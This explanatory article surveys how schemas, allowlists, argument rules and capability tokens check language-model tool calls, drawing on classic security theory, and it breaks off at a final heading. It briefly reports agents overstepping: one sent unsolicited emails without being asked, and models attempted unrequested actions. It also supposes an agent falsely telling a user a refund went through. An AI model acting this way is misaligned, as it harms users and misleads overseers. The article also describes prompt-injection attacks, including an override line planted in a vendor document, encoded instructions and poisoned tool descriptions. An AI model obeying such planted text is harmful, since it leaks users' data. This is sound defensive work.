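# What schema and allowlist checks can and cannot stop when language models use tools

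## How models call tools and where a check can be placed

A language model produces text, so by itself it can draft an email but cannot send it. Developers enable it to take actions by connecting it to tools, which are software functions that read a file, search an inbox, query a database or make a payment. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step.

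Models make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them, so developers often place ordinary code between the model and its tools to check each call before it runs. The code may compare the call with a schema (a machine-readable definition of a tool's arguments, including their types and permitted values), an allowlist (a list of permitted tools, recipients or domains, with everything else denied) or argument rules such as a payment limit. It may also require a capability token, an unforgeable credential that identifies a resource and grants limited authority over it. These checks stop some attacks and errors whatever the model does, but they miss those in which every call is permitted and only its meaning is wrong.

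### One call, from request to result

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The application passes this request to the model together with a definition of each available tool. A definition consists of a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments (OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*). The relevant tools here are `list_transactions` and `send_money`.

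The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its parts as an identifier, the tool's name and the input. The first call asks for last week's transactions. Before anything runs, the monitor, which is code outside the model, allows or denies the call. If the monitor allows it, the executor runs the function and gets the list. The application adds the list, which shows that Maria paid in $40 on Tuesday, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model then proposes a second call, `send_money` with Maria as the recipient and 40 as the amount. The monitor checks and allows this call too, the executor sends the money, and the application returns the confirmation to the model, which ends the loop by writing a closing message. If the monitor denies a call, the application can return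 the denial as the result, and the model can then try another approach.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model proposes a call and other software runs it, but the developer does not always control the step in between. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the call and its result together, after the tool has run. A developer's monitor can log such a call but cannot block it. Either the provider has to check the call before running it, or the developer has to leave the tool switched off.

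Checks can also come earlier. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) scans text for suspicious instructions before the model reads it, then applies rules to each tool call. The early scan is there because a check on tool calls acts only after the model has read the malicious text, which may already have changed the model's plan or its answer to the user. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) constrains the model's output during generation to keep it within a policy for the task.

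A reviewer can also vet a tool before anyone installs it, but *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough. An add-on's code might always call `send_email(body)`, with written instructions that tell the model how to compose the body. One version prescribes a fixed template, while another tells the model to copy in a password from the conversation. Both have the same code and interface, so reviewing only those cannot distinguish the safe version from the leaking one. Just before the call runs, the monitor can check the actual arguments and still block the call. Li and colleagues also freeze the arguments at that point, so the executor uses the same values the monitor checked.

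### How a result can steer the next call

The weak point in the loop is the step where a tool's result returns to the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses this step. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary back. Without breaking into any system, an attacker has put a line in the document telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send internal data to a stranger's address. The agent reads the document, then reads a sensitive internal file and tries to email its contents out.

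This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker plants text in data the model reads to make the model act for them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes hostile input as a command. Programmers fixed SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so the user's request and the vendor's document differ only in their content. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to constrain what the system can do with "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards".

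Filtering the input is a poor substitute because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks through outside data, includes an attack in which the model decoded and followed an instruction encoded as Base64. In another attack, a short text in the middle of a Wikipedia article made the model search for a second text that contained the real payload.

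Newer models resist prompt injection better, though not completely. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to provoke, which is more than most real attackers know. However, successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, and even at 0.5% an attacker can expect about one success in 200 attempts. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for these attacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, according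 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### The usual threat model

Most research on monitors makes the same division between what the attacker controls and what is trusted. In *Trident* (2026), the attacker can write anything into emails, web pages, files and the free-text parts of tool results, and knows how the defence works. The trusted side consists of the user, the monitor and the rules it enforces, and includes no language model. Tiffany and colleagues state that this division assumes the request really comes from the user, the tools work as documented, and no call can bypass the monitor.

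The attacker is also assumed to be able to make the model propose any call, and a model under this control is called a hijacked agent. Few real injections achieve this much, but under this assumption the defender doesn't have to guess how easily a model can be persuaded or how good future attacks will be, because the monitor blocks the same calls from any other agent that it blocks from a hijacked one.

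The trust in tools is more doubtful. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, which lets independent servers offer tools to any compatible application. The tool descriptions go into the model's prompt, so whoever writes them can try to instruct the model. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) covers servers that steer an agent while complying fully with the schema. Li and colleagues let the attacker write the tool description, the schema or the add-on itself, and *ToolFence* (2026) also covers hostile text in tool descriptions. *COPEX* (2026) tests seven attacks through this layer, in five scenarios each. Averaged over the seven attacks, the success rate against four 2026 models was between 60% and 71% when code did the scoring, although one attack never worked.

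AgentDojo, the test suite behind many of the figures in this field, has no malicious tools, but the MCPTox and ASB benchmarks do (*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, 2026). A good result on AgentDojo is therefore no evidence of safety against a malicious tool. This gap also affects defences such as *Sapien* that use tool documentation to write their rules, because a false description could shape those rules.

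### Why a deterministic check cannot be talked round

A check is deterministic if the same call in the same state always gets the same verdict and no model takes part in the decision. The state may include earlier calls and their results. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a logic language in which any finite set of facts yields exactly one answer. A language model acting as judge does not meet this definition, even when its temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. *Jev-Guard* (2026) notes that a model behind a remote service can change from one day to the next.

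A fixed check is repeatable, but its larger benefit is that it isn't open to persuasion. Suppose the rule is that `send_money` may pay only someone who sent money last week, and only the amount that person sent. Injected text can say that the payment is urgent or that the bank's security team has approved it, but the monitor compares two fields and never interprets the message. Tiffany and colleagues write that hostile data may enter a fixed check but cannot alter its criteria. The data can still affect the outcome through the fields the rule examines. Under this rule, a stranger who sent $5 last week could get $5 back, but not $5,000.

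A language model can still help write the rules. In *Sapien*, a model drafts a task policy, a set of rules for a single user request, before the agent starts work or reads any outside data. Ordinary code then enforces most of the policy, but some clauses ask a model a yes-or-no question during the run, and those checks are not deterministic.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated what happens as a model becomes easier to persuade. Attack success rose from 2.2% to 98.2% when the only defence was a warning in the prompt, and from 0.5% to 7.7% with their strictest monitor. Once they assumed a fully compromised model, the monitor's results no longer depended on the model. These figures rest on an assumed formula for how models yield to attacks, but the last result follows from the design, because the monitor makes its decisions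 without using the model.

A deterministic check can still enforce a bad rule, and a careless allowlist gives the same wrong answer every time. A monitor on tool calls also misses attacks that need no forbidden call, such as injected text that persuades the agent to abandon the task.

### Well formed, permitted, meant

Whether a tool call is well formed, whether it is permitted, and whether it is what the user meant are three separate questions. If a `send_money` call has "forty" where the schema requires a number, code can reject it as malformed without knowing anything about the user. Whether the call is permitted depends on the rules in force. If the only rule is an allowlist that includes `send_money`, a payment of any size to any account passes. Neither check can establish what the user meant. If the user wanted to refund one particular person, that information is not in the schema or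 the allowlist.

Better rules can narrow the gap between what a policy permits and what the user meant. Once the policy ties the payment to last week's transactions, code can test part of the user's intention. Other parts can't be written as exact rules. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an email that is supposed to summarise a document faithfully. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), a gateway that checked destinations and the user's stated intent blocked 238 of 240 attacker goals in AgentDojo's office tasks but only 79 of 120 in its travel tasks. The travel attacks included requests to create a calendar event or recommend a hotel, which involve no suspicious destination and do their harm through content. A semantic attack is one whose calls all satisfy the rules in force but whose harm lies in what they mean in context.

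### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers score a defence by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, and its utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures utility both with and without an attack. It uses code to inspect the final state of the simulated inbox or bank account, because a model acting as judge might be misled by the same injection as the agent.

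A guard that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but be useless, so both attack success and task completion need to be measured. A small experiment in *CT0* (2026) illustrates this. An agent faced two fixed attacks on each of 32 tasks, for 64 cases in all. Without a guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 cases (25%) and the agent completed the user's task in 42 (66%). With a guard made of fixed text patterns, the attacker never succeeded, but the agent completed the task in only 18 cases (28%).

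The gateway in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* wrongly blocked six of AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks. Five of them asked the agent to invite someone whose email address it had to find on a web page. The gateway blocked these five because it treated web pages as untrusted sources, even though the user wanted the agent to use the address it found there.

Attack success rates from different studies are not always comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues count pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, while Dziemian and colleagues count individual attempts, including the many failures of people still refining an attack. *Jev-Guard* also warns that an attack counted as a failure because it missed its goal can still have done partial damage.

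Some harmful calls happen without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues cite a browsing agent that got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI recorded low rates of the model attempting actions that users had not requested. A monitor treats such a call the same way as an injected one because it checks the call, not the reason for it. Standard scores are less informative here because an agent that deletes the wrong file and one that gives up can both appear as one uncompleted task.

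## What schemas, allowlists and argument rules guarantee by construction

A control gives a guarantee by construction when the code makes certain calls impossible, however the model behaves. Only calls that the rules allow can run, so an attacker who fully controls the model can choose among the allowed calls but cannot add new ones. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on how many harmful calls the rules still allow.

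The request to refund last week's sender shows how much each control removes. The correct call returns Maria's $40. Suppose that `send_money` takes an optional note as well as a recipient and an amount, and that the application also has a `send_email` tool for other tasks. A mistaken or hijacked model could produce any of these outputs:

- a call to `send_email`, which this task does not need
- a payment to Maria with the amount written as "forty"
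- a well-formed payment of $40 to a stranger
- the correct payment to Maria, with a phishing link in the note
- no payment, and a closing message telling the user that the refund has gone through

The table shows the result of using each of four controls alone: a schema, an allowlist containing only `list_transactions` and `send_money`, a payment limit of $100, and a rule that matches each payment with last week's transactions.

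| Output | Schema | Tool allowlist | $100 limit | Match with transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to `send_email` | Passes | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Amount of "forty" | Blocked | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| $40 to a stranger | Passes | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Phishing link in the note | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| False closing message | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

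### What a schema rules out

A schema describes the form of a tool call. Tool definitions normally use JSON Schema, a notation in which a developer can require a field, give it a type, restrict it to a list of values (an enumeration) or limit a number to a range. A schema for `send_money` might require a recipient and a numeric amount above zero. Code that validates calls against this schema will reject a call with no recipient, an amount of "forty" or an amount of minus $40, whether the call results from an attack or a mistake.

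An object schema accepts fields it does not mention unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) point out in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*. By default, then, a call can carry an extra field that no other rule checks. Setting `additionalProperties` to false limits the call to the fields the schema lists.

A precise type can prevent some calls that a security rule would otherwise have to forbid. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that write their own tools, file paths have a type whose values cannot point outside the agent's own folders. The agent cannot express a call that writes elsewhere on the machine, so the monitor doesn't need to forbid one.

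No such type distinguishes Maria from the stranger, because both have valid accounts. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) points out that a schema can reject a malformed payout account number but cannot establish that the agent has permission to pay a well-formed one.

### Forcing valid output and checking it afterwards

Software can apply a schema after a model has written a call or while the model is writing it, which is called constrained generation. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and in constrained generation the software lets it choose only tokens that keep the output valid. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers. In strict mode, the call contains the number 2, whereas without it the model might write the text "two" or "2". Strict mode also guarantees that the model names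 a tool from the list it received. OpenAI distinguishes its version from the older JSON mode, which ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it matches the schema.

Validation before execution examines the finished call and can reject it. It covers more calls than constrained generation, which applies only to calls that the model writes with the setting switched on. A validator in the monitor checks every call that arrives, including any that other software has altered on the way. Constrained generation also supports only part of JSON Schema, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, and some of the company's client libraries validate the response again. When OpenAI launched its version in August 2024, the developer Simon Willison noted the same kind of limit, along with a requirement that every object forbid undeclared fields.

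The two methods also differ when the model lacks a value it needs. If the model has no way to determine how much Maria paid, strict mode still makes it write a number, and an invented 50 is as valid as the correct 40. A validator that receives "forty" returns an error, so the application can at least detect that something went wrong. Constrained generation is useful mainly because it saves retries, and a security guarantee still requires the check before execution.

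*Only What You've Signed up For* extends constrained generation from the form of a call to its values. It uses diffusion language models, which refine a whole output over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. If the user asks the agent to share a report with Alice, the software repeatedly steers the recipient field towards Alice and the permission field towards "view only" as the model generates the call. No attack succeeded when the researchers supplied the task policies themselves. The restriction on values produced this result, and a monitor that enforced the same restriction on finished calls would block the same recipients.

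### Allowlists of tools, destinations and commands

A tool allowlist is the simplest control to enforce, because the monitor only has to look up the tool's name. In the refund example, the allowlist excludes `send_email`, which blocks every attack that needs to send an email. The application can also leave unlisted tools out of the model's prompt, as *L3M* does. A hijacked model could still write the name of an omitted tool, so the executor also has to refuse names that aren't on the list.

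An allowlist of tools permits any call to a listed tool, so the payment to the stranger passes. Popular agent software often restricts only the choice of tool. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of two widely used frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools the agent has. None checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorised, although a developer can add such a check, and Stripe's remote service may have its own. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker. A monitor with a list of verified accounts blocked the same call.

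A destination allowlist narrows the choice further by listing permitted recipients, accounts, web domains or folders. A fixed list of payees would stop the payment to the stranger. It would also stop the refund to Maria unless she were already on the list. Nobody knows whom the agent should pay until it has read the transactions.

A destination allowlist's effectiveness depends on where the wrong values come from. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a simplified domain allowlist modelled on Progent, an earlier policy system. It blocked 19 of 20 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, most of which pointed to outside destinations, and allowed all 20 legitimate tasks. The researchers then built 50 cases in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material. In one, the user asked the agent to write to their manager,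 and the agent picked the legal team's address from the company directory. The allowlist let 39 of the 50 through, because addresses like the legal team's are at permitted domains. Such errors can happen without an attacker if the directory is out of date or the agent guesses wrong.

Commands need to be restricted, as destinations do. An agent with terminal access can run any program on the machine, and a command allowlist restricts it to named ones. In their tests, Tiffany and colleagues required every policy to put a condition on terminal commands, for example that the command must be `grep`, which searches text. But `grep` can print the contents of any file it has permission to read, so a useful rule also has to restrict the files.

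Some monitors block known bad patterns instead of permitting only listed calls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor with 22 patterns for attacks such as database and shell injection. It blocked every attack in the paper's own collection, but wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries that contained the word OR. Yuan and colleagues accept that new variants may get through. A list of forbidden patterns gives a much weaker guarantee than an allowlist, because it permits any call its writers did not think to forbid.

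### Argument rules and the payment to a stranger

An argument rule is a condition, written in code, on the values in a call. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) lists the common kinds: a text pattern, a range, an enumeration, a requirement that a path stay inside a folder, and conditions that link two fields. It also includes budgets, which limit the number or cost of calls over a whole run.

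Payment rules show the care these conditions need. ScopeGate, the monitor that Mellafe Zuvic built, takes a call through the following steps and denies it at the first failure:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Every restricted argument must have a value from its allowlist.
3. The amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For a call with side effects, the trusted part of the application must have supplied an idempotency key, an identifier by which the payment system can recognise a repeat of the same payment.

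Any error in the monitor also counts as a denial. In an early version, the third step denied amounts greater than the ceiling. This let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every such comparison is false. The corrected rule allows an amount only if it is a finite number within the range.

A limit reduces the damage from a wrong payment but does not prevent it. The $40 payment to the stranger is under the $100 limit, and without a budget a hijacked agent could make ten such payments. An ownership check, which tests whether a resource belongs to the user, would stop an airline agent from cancelling another customer's reservation. It would not stop the payment to the stranger, because the money comes from the user's own account.

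The rule that does stop this payment connects the call to an earlier result. Let T be the list of transactions that the bank returned. The monitor keeps its own copy of T, and applies this condition:

> Allow `send_money(recipient, amount)` only if T contains an incoming payment of `amount` from `recipient` in the last seven days that no earlier call in this task has refunded.

The stranger does not appear in T, so the monitor denies the call. The rule works even if nobody knew Maria's name in advance. Tiffany and colleagues call such rules stateful because the decision depends on what the agent has already done and read. Rules that check each call on its own cannot express this condition. *ToolFence* makes the same distinction for each argument. The policy can fix a value before the run, derive it from a named field of an earlier result, or leave it free. For the refund, the policy derives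 the recipient and the amount and leaves the note free.

The choice of field matters because outsiders can write some of them. A bank's transaction record contains a sender and an amount, which the bank fills in, and often a description, which the sender writes. If the rule accepted an account number from the description, anyone could send a few cents and name the account to receive the "refund". *AGENTCAP* (2026) has policy authors mark selected fields of the application's own data as trusted and treat free text as untrusted. The policy can then permit a payment the user requested and still reject a recipient taken from a document.

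Even this rule does not fully capture the request. If two people sent money last week, it permits a refund to either of them, because the user's wording leaves the choice open. CapLite, a defence by Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), instead asks the user to confirm any recipient that the request describes but does not name.

Sigdel and Baral compared layers of control by replaying recorded sequences of tool calls into which they had inserted unsafe ones. Schema validation blocked none of the unsafe calls, either alone or with a tool allowlist. Adding argument rules and budgets raised the share blocked to 60%, but task success fell from 36% to 13%. The zero for schemas is odd, because the planned errors included wrong types, which a schema check should catch. The fall in task success may also be larger than it would be for a real agent, since a recorded sequence cannot try another call after a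 denial. The pattern still fits the refund example, in which only a rule about argument values can block a well-formed call to a permitted tool.

### Authority and payload arguments

The check against last week's transactions covers the recipient and amount but not the note. The recipient is an authority argument, which decides whom or what a call affects, while the note is a payload argument, which carries free text. Ameur and colleagues count an argument as authority-bearing if changing its value can change the recipient, the resource or the power with which the call runs. In their four test tools, the authority-bearing arguments are an email's recipient and attachment, a calendar event's participants, a file's path and a query's endpoint. The email's subject and body, the event's description and the file's contents are payload arguments.

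The same source can be acceptable for one kind of argument and dangerous for another. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a web page that is allowed to determine the body of an email but not its recipient. A monitor that blocked every call containing text from the web would make the agent useless for summarising web pages. One that checks each argument separately can allow the summary in the body and accept only a recipient the user asked for.

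Ameur and colleagues tested their monitor against 200 attacks, each of which corrupted one argument. The monitor blocked all 134 attacks on authority arguments and all 34 on database queries, but 24 of the 32 attacks on content fields succeeded. The eight content attacks it blocked were changes to event dates. The researchers gave the monitor a correct statement of what the user wanted and correct labels for the planted documents, so the test measured enforcement and not the harder job of interpreting a request. The overall attack success rate of 12% is not very informative by itself, because it depends on how many content attacks the test includes.

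Code can check the refund's recipient and amount because each has one correct value to compare against. It can't check the note this way, because there are countless acceptable notes and countless harmful ones, and no field distinguishes them. A rule against web addresses would stop the phishing link in the example, but it would pass a note asking Maria to phone a false number about her account. The developer can restore the guarantee only by removing the free text, for instance by dropping the note or offering a few fixed phrases such as "Refund", and the user can then no longer write a personal note. Li and colleagues' add-on gives up free text in the same way by using a fixed email template.

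The monitor never checks the false closing message because the model writes it directly to the user without calling a tool. The guarantees in Tiffany et al. and Xu et al. do not cover the final answer either. An application can reduce the harm by displaying the executor's record of payments next to the model's message, so the user can see that no refund took place even though no code has checked whether the message is true.

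Someone also has to assign each argument the correct role. Ameur and colleagues tried to infer the roles of 150 arguments of third-party tools automatically, but their method missed about a quarter of the authority arguments, which then skip the strict check. Xu and colleagues use a safer default and treat every argument of a tool that changes something as an authority argument unless its schema marks it as free text, a date or a simple option.

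### Narrow tools and general ones

Argument rules work only when a tool's arguments state what the call will do. Tiffany and colleagues contrast `send_money(recipient, amount)` with `run_python(source)`, which takes an entire program as text. A schema can confirm that `source` is text, and an allowlist can permit or deny the tool as a whole. Any finer rule would require predicting what the program will do when it runs. If the program pays the stranger, the monitor has no separate recipient field to compare with the transactions, because the single `source` argument serves as both authority and payload.

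Database queries lie between these extremes. A query is also text, but it follows a formal grammar, so a monitor can parse it and reject whole classes of statement, such as those that delete or change data. Ameur and colleagues blocked all 34 attacks on queries this way. When they switched off the grammar checks, 24 ran. The checks would still pass a permitted kind of query that reads the wrong customer's record, unless another rule restricts which records the agent may read.

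The usual remedy for general tools is to avoid them. Tiffany and colleagues switched off the Python tool for every agent in one of their two test suites, which made a handful of tasks harder or impossible. A developer can also replace a general tool with several narrow ones whose arguments the monitor can check. This suits a banking assistant better than a coding agent, whose work is largely running new programs. For a coding agent, the enforceable limits have to come from the environment where the programs run, such as restrictions on which files and network addresses they can reach.

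### What the guarantee depends on

Every call has to pass through the monitor. *AEGIS* attaches to the software libraries through which an agent normally makes calls, and Yuan and colleagues state that it does not cover calls made outside them. Taking the credentials away from the agent closes this gap. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the model never holds the keys to the payment or refund system, and the executor rejects any action without a capability token that the control system issued for that exact action. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from a weaker one, in which the prompt only tells the model that risky calls need a token. A model can ignore the prompt, but it cannot get past an executor that verifies the token. Tokens can also expire or allow a limited number of uses, as in *SafeHarness* (2026), so that a hijacked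 agent cannot repeat an approved call indefinitely.

The monitor also has to convert values to a standard form before comparing them, which is called normalisation. The same address can differ in letter case, contain invisible characters or use look-alike letters from another alphabet. If the monitor fails to recognise a variant, an allowlist usually blocks the call wrongly, whereas a list of forbidden values lets it through. Faulty comparison code can also make an allowlist let through calls it should block. Ameur and colleagues found that their code had treated a list of recipients as one piece of text, so a call with an extra address at the end could pass. They fixed this by checking each recipient separately.

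Strict checks can also reject legitimate requests because of how users word them. Ameur and colleagues tested a check that required every authority value to appear word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 cases they had built from trusted material, but it also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or a server indirectly. Their own monitor looked up phrases such as "my manager" in a directory and handled all 100 cases correctly. However, they had compiled the directory by hand, and anyone who can change it can change whom the agent writes to.

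A complete policy covers arguments as well as tools. Policies commonly deny unlisted tools by default, but unlisted arguments can go unchecked. ScopeGate checks only the arguments that its policy restricts, and Tiffany and colleagues allow any value for an argument that the rule does not mention. In one of their generated policies, a misspelt parameter name left the real parameter unrestricted. Comparing the policy with the tool's schema would have exposed the mistake.

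Researchers disagree about who may write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no model write any part of it at any stage, because an attacker who can influence the model could then widen the agent's permissions. Tiffany and colleagues accept a model's draft because that model has read no outside data. Their approach can produce a rule for a refund that no operator anticipated, but the draft may be bad. A policy written entirely by people avoids that risk, but the operator has to foresee the kinds of requests users will make. This is realistic for a payments service with a few fixed operations, but much less so for a general assistant.

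Tool definitions have to come from a trusted party. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a protocol through which websites offer tools directly to agents. It showed that an untrusted script on the page could steer models towards a malicious tool through its name, its description or a label marking it as safe. A schema check does not detect this, since a call to the malicious tool matches the schema the attacker supplied. Lee and colleagues recommend tying each tool's identity to its origin. *ToolFence* keeps a reviewed list of tools and schemas for the monitor, separate from the third-party descriptions the agent reads. *SafeHarness* signs each description when the developer registers the tool and blocks the call if the description has since changed. The signature cannot show that the original description was truthful, so someone still has to review it.

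Finally, a monitor and an executor may read the same call differently, so the action that runs may not be the one the monitor approved. The remedy is to parse the call once, keep only the fields in the approved schema, and give the executor the parsed result instead of the original text. In tests by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, this design stopped all 7,412 inputs they had crafted to cause such a disagreement. To catch changes after approval, Ameur and colleagues' monitor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved call, recomputes it immediately before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the two differ.

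## What security theory says about the limits of checking actions

In the 1960s and 1970s, computer scientists designed checks that sit between an untrusted program and the things it can affect, for use on computers that many people shared. Later research proved which rules such checks can enforce. These results don't depend on how the untrusted program works internally, so they also apply to language model agents.

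### Reference monitors and least privilege

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on US Air Force computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The main threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

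Existing systems failed these requirements. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended the check while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system could have counted as the monitor then, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson's principle is that code which runs unchecked becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. A language model that decides whether a call looks safe is therefore part of the monitor, and nobody can test a language model completely.

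The panel thought it was already feasible to build a secure system if it only answered database queries and users could not turn those queries into general programming. Narrow tools are easier to secure than general ones for the same reason.

A reference monitor enforces permissions that someone else has chosen. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends choosing them by least privilege, giving each program and user only the privileges the job requires. An agent that summarises a mailbox can then read email but not send it. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, but the privileges the job requires can still be misused.

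Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend denying access unless it is explicitly permitted, as an allowlist does. One reason they give is that people soon notice a mistake that blocks legitimate work but may not notice one that lets something through.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access and a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The second requirement is difficult to meet with an agent. The monitor can identify which agent sent a call, but the call doesn't show whether it resulted from the user's request or from a line in a web page. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that designers who focus too narrowly on unbreakable mechanisms can overestimate how secure the rest of the system is.

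### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers changed the compiler, which was in a directory called SYSX, to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in STAT, a file in the same directory. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.

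SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

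Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became unsafe when the compiler received its licence.

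According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, so the compiler could open the debugging file with the customer's authority alone. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority unrelated to files.

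*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. An agent logged in to a user's email, calendar and bank has ambient authority over all three. An attacker who can get the agent to use a particular name or account number needs no authority of their own.

### Joining the name to the authority

The word "capability" in "capability token" comes from Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a 1965 MIT report published as a journal article in 1966. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Levy's history of the field, their hypothetical operating system used capabilities to solve several problems, including sharing data between programs, protecting programs from each other and naming the objects they use.

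In Hardy's repair, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT instead of the licence over the whole directory, and the customer supplies a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. To overwrite BILL, a customer would now have to supply a capability for it. The customer doesn't have one, so the attack fails without anyone having written a rule about BILL.

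The repair works because naming a file and having permission to use it are no longer separate. Previously, the compiler used its own licence to access whatever file the customer named. Miller and colleagues call the new property "no designation without authority".

Even an attacker who controlled the compiler couldn't touch the billing records, because the compiler has no capability for BILL. The attacker could still make it write rubbish into STAT, because the compiler decides which capability to use for each output. Miller and colleagues likewise say that a program avoids confusion only by keeping track of what each authority is for. A programmer can build that tracking into a compiler, but nobody can rely on a language model to do it after the model has read an attacker's instructions.

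### "Pay the bill in this file"

Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay the bill in this file". The file appears to be a plumber's bill for $180, but an attacker has replaced the plumber's account number with their own. The user has the right to spend the money and has asked the agent to spend it. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked and reads the file correctly will pay the attacker.

The application might issue a capability that covers a single payment of up to $200 from the household account within the next ten minutes. The agent then cannot empty the account, pay twice, use the user's savings or send email. The attacker can get at most $200, but might have got everything if the application had given the agent the user's full banking login.

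The capability cannot establish that the account belongs to the plumber or that the user owes $180. Hardy's fix doesn't help, because it requires whoever names the target to supply the authority to use it. An honest compiler customer can do this, since they have permission to write to their own output file, but an honest plumber has no authority over the user's bank account. A rule that accepted only payees named by someone with that authority would reject every outside bill, including genuine ones.

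The user could supply both parts by choosing the plumber from a list of saved payees. The application would then issue a capability to pay that plumber, and the altered account number in the file would have no effect. This defence works, but it requires the user to make the decision that the original request left to the agent, and it doesn't work for a plumber the user has never paid. If the application instead fills in the payee by reading the file, it will issue a valid capability to pay the attacker.

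A signature on the file also doesn't show whether its text should be acted on. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* describes a trusted program that signs whatever it collects, including text an attacker wrote, so the signature shows only which program passed the text on. Code needs better data to decide whether to act on the text. The refund rule works because the bank itself records who paid and how much. A company could likewise compare each bill with a purchase order and a verified list of suppliers, but a household usually has no such records.

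### How software issues and checks a token

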